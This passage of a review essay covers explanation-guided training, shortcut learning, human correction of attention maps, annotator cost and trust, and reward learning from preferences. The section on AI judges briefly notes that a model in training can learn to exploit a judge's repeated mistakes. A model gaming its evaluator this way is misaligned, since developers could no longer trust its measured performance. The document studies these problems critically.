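The X-ray experiments can't show directly which evidence a network used, because the camera view can't be separated from the chest in the image. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built pictures from separable parts. Each shows an item of clothing, from one of ten types, pasted onto a small photograph, and the network has to name the item. The shortcut is a coloured patch in the corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a tint over the whole picture. It matched the type of clothing in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of training pictures, but only in 10 per cent of the shifted test pictures, as expected by chance.

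They trained networks with each of the four VisFIS objectives separately and with all of them together. Sufficiency, here training on additional copies that show only the clothing, raised accuracy on the shifted test by up to 4.8 points on average. Invariance and alignment, which constrain the map, raised it by at most 1.6 points. But invariance and alignment raised plausibility, the share of the map's total value that fell on the clothing, by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency raised it by much less.

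These accuracy gains are biased upward. For every objective and every shortcut, the researchers tried five values of λ and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test pictures, although an appendix mentions a validation set instead. The best of five results is partly due to luck, and a developer without shifted pictures could not choose λ this way. The comparison between objectives should be less affected, since the researchers tried the same five values for each.

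To find out what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues showed them the clothing on a plain background, and separately the shortcut without the clothing. They defined a network's preference for the right evidence as

$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

where A is the accuracy on each kind of picture. A network that scored 60 per cent from the clothing alone and 80 per cent from the patch alone would have a Φ of −20 points. Ordinary networks relied mainly on the patch at every strength of the shortcut, and on the background and tint mostly at the highest. Sufficiency shifted them most clearly towards the clothing.

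Part of that shift, the better accuracy on clothing against a plain background, is to be expected, because the sufficiency objective adds such pictures to the training data. The drop in accuracy when the model is given only the shortcut is stronger evidence, as is the improvement on ordinary pictures with a random shortcut.

Sufficiency worked best for patches and strong background shortcuts, which disappear when only the clothing is left. It helped less with tints, because the clothing remains tinted. Invariance and alignment were more competitive on tints, but their gains were small and inconsistent.

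The researchers measured faithfulness by removing pixels in the order of the map's scores. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first, and late when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first. When the background matched the clothing in 95 per cent of training pictures, sufficiency improved the network's accuracy and its preference for the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods.

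The result makes sense because the uncorrected network depends on a small patch, so a map that highlights the patch describes the network very accurately. An explanation can therefore score high on faithfulness even when the network uses the wrong evidence. In one of the patch experiments, the combined objectives improved accuracy, preference and plausibility, but faithfulness fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the map towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people start to optimise it.

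The results were similar overall with a pretrained transformer, though there was less room for improvement. But the images were small and artificial, and a program supplied perfect masks. The combined objective also reused the settings chosen for its parts, so it might have done better if tuned as a whole.

### Maps that settle on the tumour

Many studies of explanation training report how well the explanation maps overlap with regions that experts marked, and treat an increase as progress. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues tested that assumption in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026). They trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scans of 233 patients. An extra loss term encouraged consistent Grad-CAM maps, so that flipping a scan, for example, should also flip its map.

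The maps shifted towards the tumours. Their highest point lay inside the tumour in 36.02 per cent of scans, up from 27.24, and the share of the map's total value inside it rose from 11.17 to 18.01 per cent. Three tests of faithfulness gave conflicting results. The insertion score, measured by revealing the most highlighted pixels first, improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score, measured by removing them first, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A test that removes whole regions gave 0.57 for both networks. Results also differed by tumour type, with the insertion score rising for gliomas and falling for meningiomas.

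Like occlusion, these tests have the problem of giving the model unusual inputs, and their results depend on how the missing pixels are filled in. Akter and colleagues therefore treat the results as complementary evidence and don't conclude that faithfulness fell.

The dataset gives a reason to separate a map's overlap with the tumour from the network's reliance on the tumour. Earlier work had shown that parts of these scans outside the tumour can predict its type, partly because of how the slices were selected. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right about 94 per cent of the time or more, but their maps peaked inside the tumour in only 7 and 13 per cent of scans. If the networks did use the surroundings, a map that pointed there would be correct, and training that moved it onto the tumour could hide what the networks were using.

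The study provides little evidence about human correction, because the loss used no human marks and the tumour outlines served only to evaluate the maps. All the experiments used the same random seed, so the five-fold test shows how results vary between groups of patients but not between training runs. The study is relevant to how researchers interpret correction studies, many of which rely on the same overlap scores.

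### Controls for a convincing experiment

Testing human correction requires a second copy of the network that receives the same number of updates on the same images, but without the person's marks. In the study of DeepFuse, the correction interface, such a comparison showed that most of the gain came from fine-tuning alone.

Researchers should also train other copies of the network on wrong marks. Inverted marks test whether the direction of the signal matters, and random marks test whether its content does. Marks borrowed from a different image are a stricter test than random ones, because they keep the typical size, number and central position of human marks and lose only their connection to the picture. Researchers should try both fixed random marks and ones redrawn during training, since a network can learn a fixed mistake. They should also compare every copy with the one trained without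 marks. On CLEVR-XAI, correct marks beat fixed random ones by 10.5 points, but more than a third of that gap came from the random marks making performance worse.

The test data should include images in which the shortcut is absent or misleading, and the researchers should choose λ on separate images. Accuracy on ordinary data and on the training set is also worth reporting. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a network that had learned to use the picture could do well under a shift without losing much accuracy on its training questions. A large drop in training accuracy suggests that the extra term mostly disrupted what the network had learned.

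Studies should report accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness separately, because each rose in some experiment while another fell. They should include attribution maps from at least one method that the loss did not use. When Dembinsky's group trained networks on input gradients, plausibility improved most on maps closely related to those gradients and less on maps from occlusion or LIME, so reporting only input gradients would have overstated the improvement. Several faithfulness tests are better than one, because the tests disagreed on the brain scans.

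Researchers who know the shortcut can also test for it without any map. They can paste the metal token onto X-rays that lack it, remove it from those that have it, and count how often the diagnosis changes.

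## The cost and reliability of the people in the loop

Mitsuhara and colleagues had 43 people edit 30,917 attention maps, and the error on 100 ImageNet categories fell by 0.28 points. The researchers don't report how long the editing took. At an assumed 30 seconds per map, it would have taken about 258 hours, or six hours per person. Whether that is a good use of people's time depends on what else they could have done with it and how reliable their corrections are.

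### What a signal costs

Some simpler tasks have been timed. The last column of the table shows how long each would take if it had as many items as Mitsuhara's group had maps.

| Task | Seconds per item | Hours for 30,917 items |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two short clips | 3–5 | 26–43 |
| Clicking on an image to correct its map | 5.3–6.7 | 46–57 |
| Outlining the right region | 7.3–8.7 | 63–74 |
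| Editing an attention map (assumed) | 30 | 258 |

The first row comes from Christiano's contractors. The next two come from He's group, whose participants corrected a network that distinguished aeroplanes from boats. If editing an attention map took no longer than those participants took to draw an outline, the estimate of 258 hours would be three or four times too high. But Mitsuhara's editors may have needed more time, because they had harder categories and could keep adjusting a map while watching its effect on the network's answers.

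Comparisons are only this quick when the clips last a second or two. Reading two chatbot answers of 200 words each would take over a minute and a half at 250 words a minute. Each comparison also requires a person to look at two items, and Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that the same number of ratings requires half as much viewing. In their study, eight people rated clips of simulated robots, 100 per task, and reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

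Gaze recorded during a task adds equipment costs but no extra time.

The time spent on corrections could instead be spent on ordinary labelling. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed 15 studies in which people, real or simulated, used explanations to correct text models. One study compared the improvement from corrections with the improvement from labelling for the same amount of time, and another compared how long each method took to reach the same improvement. None of the 15 counted everything the corrections required, which includes computing the explanations and retraining the model as well as the person's time.

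### The order of good and bad explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, people review explanations one after another, so earlier ones may affect how they correct later ones. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues that found this kind of order effect. People who saw a model succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves, while people who saw it fail early underestimated it. However, Nourani's participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the model's outputs, so Pesenti's group tested order effects in a task closer to explanation correction.

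Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that supposedly showed what a classifier had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The researchers measured feedback accuracy as the share of the true face area that the participant's box covered.

In the first experiment, 359 people reviewed 40 images each. The box was in the right place on 60 per cent of the images for everyone, but the timing of the errors differed by group. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second. For another it fell from 80 to 40, and for a third it stayed at 60.

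Average accuracy was 0.76 in the first two groups and 0.75 in the third. When the model's box was wrong, accuracy was 0.70 in the group with falling performance and 0.67 in the group with constant performance. Pesenti and colleagues say this difference may be noise.

The order of the errors most clearly affected agreement with the model, measured as the share of the model's box that the participant's box covered. Half of the misplaced boxes overlapped the face by 25 per cent, so a person who corrected every box perfectly would still average 0.125 on them. On difficult images, agreement with misplaced boxes was 0.19 in the group that saw most of the errors early and 0.24 in the other two groups. Early errors seem to have made people slightly more willing to overrule the model.

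The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 images. The researchers told participants that the model had been updated between the sessions. In the first session, the boxes were right on 40, 60 or 80 per cent of images, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. Accuracy in the second session was 0.78 in all three groups. On misplaced boxes, it ranged only from 0.68 after the worst first session to 0.70 after the best, and agreement did not differ significantly between groups. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear about an update. In both experiments, all the groups rated the model similarly for accuracy and trustworthiness.

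Difficulty mattered far more than order. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on difficult ones.

These results are reassuring about order effects, but they are weaker evidence of the corrections' value. The classifier was fictitious and no network was trained on the boxes, so we don't know whether boxes with this much error would have improved one. Ghitu's group found that shifted masks reduce a network's accuracy. The participants also knew from the start that the face was the right evidence. First impressions could have more influence on someone reviewing explanations of X-ray diagnoses, who has to decide what the right evidence is.

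### Trust after giving feedback

Giving feedback can change what people think of a model. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 people to review 90 photographs in three rounds. The researchers had placed boxes on the photographs by hand but presented them as the output of a face detector. Some participants only said whether the boxes were right. Others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that the detector would learn from these corrections between rounds. Across the study's versions, the detector's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent, fell from 90 to 70, or stayed at 80, but each version had 18 errors in total.

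Earlier studies of human teams had found that people trust a decision-maker more if their input is considered and less if it is ignored. Honeycutt and colleagues expected the same pattern, but people who corrected the detector's boxes trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved.

One possible reason was that participants expected the detector to learn and felt let down. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), tested this by varying whether participants believed their feedback was changing the system. This belief made no significant difference, but, as before, correcting the boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy. All groups thought the detector had become worse over time, although its accuracy was constant.

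The researchers then ran two experiments with a text classifier, in which people adjusted the list of words that best identified a text's topic. Here, correcting the system reduced neither trust nor perceived accuracy, and all the groups thought it had improved although it had not. The researchers suggest that a wrong box on an image is plainly an error, whereas the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion, so adjusting it feels more like fitting the system to one's own view. The change from images to text could also have contributed.

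Participants were wrong about the system's progress in both settings. Developers therefore can't rely on users' impressions to find out whether corrections have worked.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a study with the opposite result, in which people lost trust after seeing a poor model's explanations and regained some of it when they could give feedback. Because the findings on trust conflict, the two researchers consider it safer for developers or experts, rather than end users, to make the corrections, although some faults may be noticeable only to end users.

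### Disagreement and limited attention

Careful people can mark the same picture differently, and even the ClickMe players' maps agreed only partly. Ratings also varied in the study by Kharyal and colleagues, where participants used anywhere from 4 to 12 grades and often gave different grades to clips that scored about the same on the task's built-in reward formula.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest relying on several people instead of one, but say that how to combine conflicting feedback is still an open problem. They also report that people tend to correct the few features that most contradict their expectations and ignore the rest, and that laypeople are bad at adjusting a feature's weight numerically. This is a problem for methods like that of Michiels's group, which ask an expert how much a feature should have contributed.

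An even split of votes does not always mean that two answers are equally good. One may be much better in a way that is hard to notice, such as a fluent answer's subtle error. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in reward. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates them with a formula for the log odds of choosing the first answer:

$$\ln\frac{P(1\succ 2)}{P(2\succ 1)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

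Here Δ is the gap in quality that the person would find after careful thought, β measures how much attention she gives to the comparison, and η covers habits unrelated to quality, such as favouring a familiar format. If η is 0, people choose the better answer 57 per cent of the time both when the gap is 3 and β is 0.1 and when the gap is 0.3 and β is 1, so the votes alone cannot distinguish a large gap judged with little attention from a small gap judged with more.

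If β were the same for every pair, low attention would only shrink the scale of the rewards. When β differs between pairs, a reward model can learn the wrong ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. A is the most accurate but dry, so it takes careful reading to see that A is better than B or C, while B is obviously better than C. The log odds might be 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. The majority is then right for every pair, with 52, 52 and 62 per cent of the votes.

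A Bradley-Terry reward model must give each answer a single score. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit is about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. B's large win over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not help, because these scores are the best fit to the exact proportions.

Low attention also makes votes less informative, and the number of votes needed grows roughly as 1/β². Suppose one of two answers is better by 1, and developers want at most a 5 per cent chance of picking the wrong one. Under Xing's bound, they need at least 4 votes if β is 1 and at least 325 if β is 0.1. Hurrying annotators to save money can therefore increase the total cost.

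Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in two existing datasets. In the first, 25 people made 31,854 comparisons of two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The measured equivalent of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. At the smallest difference in angle, these values correspond to choosing correctly about 61 and 94 per cent of the time.

Response times in the same data averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The times therefore gave information about the size of the difference that individual choices almost entirely lacked, and Xing recommends that annotation platforms record them. It is uncertain whether this would help with written answers, because a reader who overlooks an error may decide as quickly as one who finds the choice easy.

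The second dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. If each chatbot had a single score that explained all the votes, the log odds around any loop of chatbots (A over B, B over C, C over A) would add up to zero. In 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots, 4.2 per cent of the variation did not fit any set of scores, while chance alone would produce an average of 2.5 per cent. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Limited attention may not be the cause, since the votes combine many people and questions.

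### Simulated users

A simulated user gives the same answer every time and pays full attention. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that real people are sometimes inaccurate, frustrated or interrupted, and that simulation cannot fully capture this. Four of the 15 studies in their survey used simulated feedback.

Simulation can also make a method look better than it is. In reinforcement learning experiments, the program simulating the human often rates behaviour with the task's built-in reward formula, and the researchers then score the trained agent with the same formula. The method only has to recover an existing formula, even though it is meant for tasks that have none. Similarly, nobody has to discover the shortcut in simulated experiments on explanation correction.

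*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) includes a review of 45 studies of learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024. According to Kharyal and colleagues, who cite the review, researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves. Of the studies with human participants, only 41 per cent included non-experts, and none described the participants in enough detail to show whom the results might apply to.

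Results with real people's ratings are not always much worse than with simulated ones. Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between reward models trained on the two. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each grade and penalises the reward model for ranking the clips in a different order from the person, so one person can use 4 grades and another 12. With human ratings, agents trained with R4 learned faster and scored higher than those trained with an earlier method that assigns each grade a fixed range of reward. But only seven people rated one task and six the other, and the final scores still came from the built-in formulas.

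### Choosing what people review

A program can save people time by selecting the examples they see. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe methods that show people only the model's mistakes on validation data, a varied set of explanations that together represent the whole model, or unlabelled examples likely to be informative. Choosing typical maps, as He's group did, can also save time.

Techniques for making better use of ratings can bring only modest gains when the rest of the method already works well. Kharyal's group collected more ratings early in training and sampled clips from both high- and low-scoring behaviour. In two of three tasks, R4 did about as well without either technique.

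People still make the corrections, so letting the program select examples adds no errors to them. But the selection affects which faults people find, because examples the model is uncertain about seldom reveal a shortcut. Pesenti and colleagues also cite an argument that examples chosen by the program can give people too favourable a view of the model, and that people should sometimes choose examples themselves.

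In preference learning, the usual rule is to ask people about pairs for which the reward model predicts a close vote. Xing's analysis shows a weakness in this rule, which is that a vote may be close because people can't see the difference. Asking more people to judge the same pair in the same way will then reveal little. Giving them more time, or pointing out claims to check, could help more.

### AI judges

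An AI model can also make the judgements itself. Robotics researchers have used vision-language models to decide whether a robot has finished a task, estimate its progress, or choose the better of two behaviours. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Such judges can save almost all of the rating time and supply fresh comparisons throughout training.

An AI judge's agreement with people on ordinary cases is only a partial guide to its quality. Occasional slips by different people tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a single AI judge may make the same mistake every time, and a model in training can learn to exploit it. Gong and colleagues note that current vision-language models are poor at perceiving motion and changes of state, which often determine whether a robot has succeeded. A reward model used as the judge could also pass on people's preference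 for surface features such as length. A small set of careful human judgements on difficult cases would be the most useful check, since a judge's errors are hardest to notice there.

### Attention maps from a vision-language model

Gong and colleagues used a vision-language model to replace another human signal, the gaze recordings that show a robot or driving program where to look. For each demonstration, the model receives 25 frames and writes a summary of the task and a list of objects that might appear. An object detector then finds these objects in every frame and tracks them. Whenever an object enters or leaves the scene, the vision-language model is given the current frame and the expert's action, and selects the objects that mattered for that action. In a driving scene, it should select a pedestrian on the road but not one on the pavement.

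The program turns the selected objects into a map g by drawing a soft spot around the centre of each one. It also includes spots from the previous four frames, with the oldest at about a quarter of full strength and more than twice as wide. Training uses the loss

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\bigl\lVert (1-g)\odot\psi^2\bigr\rVert_2$$

where ψ contains the network's features at each position. The second term is large when the network has strong features in places that the map leaves out. The maps are only necessary during training.

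The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator that scores success, safety and efficiency. On routes from the training data, its average score was 62.36 per cent, compared with 47.83 for ordinary imitation. On new routes, it scored 30.17, compared with 12.20. It also scored higher than six methods that used recorded human gaze, though it beat the best of them by only about two points. Each average covered 20 drives and had a standard error of three or four points, so the results show only that the machine-made maps can do about as well as gaze.

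Much of the gain depended on the spots carried over from earlier frames. Without them, the scores were 49.83 and 16.04, only slightly above ordinary imitation. The comparison with gaze may therefore partly reflect how each method built its maps.

On a real robot arm, the method succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts at lifting a carrot or pulling a pot, compared with 8 of 40 for ordinary imitation. The difference was largest with distracting objects in the background, where the method succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and ordinary imitation in 1 of 20. The test did not include a gaze-based method.

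Gong and colleagues did not measure how closely their maps matched human gaze. The two probably differ, because the maps mark where important objects are or just were, while people also look ahead, as the operators did in the ball-catching task that Zhou's group used.

Machine-made maps also contain errors. The object detector could not find the robot's gripper, so the researchers had to train a second detector for it. The vision-language model assesses each object's importance only once, at the start of a stretch in which the same objects stay in view. If a pedestrian is on the pavement at that moment and then steps into the road, the map still leaves her out, and the loss trains the network to suppress the features that should make it brake.
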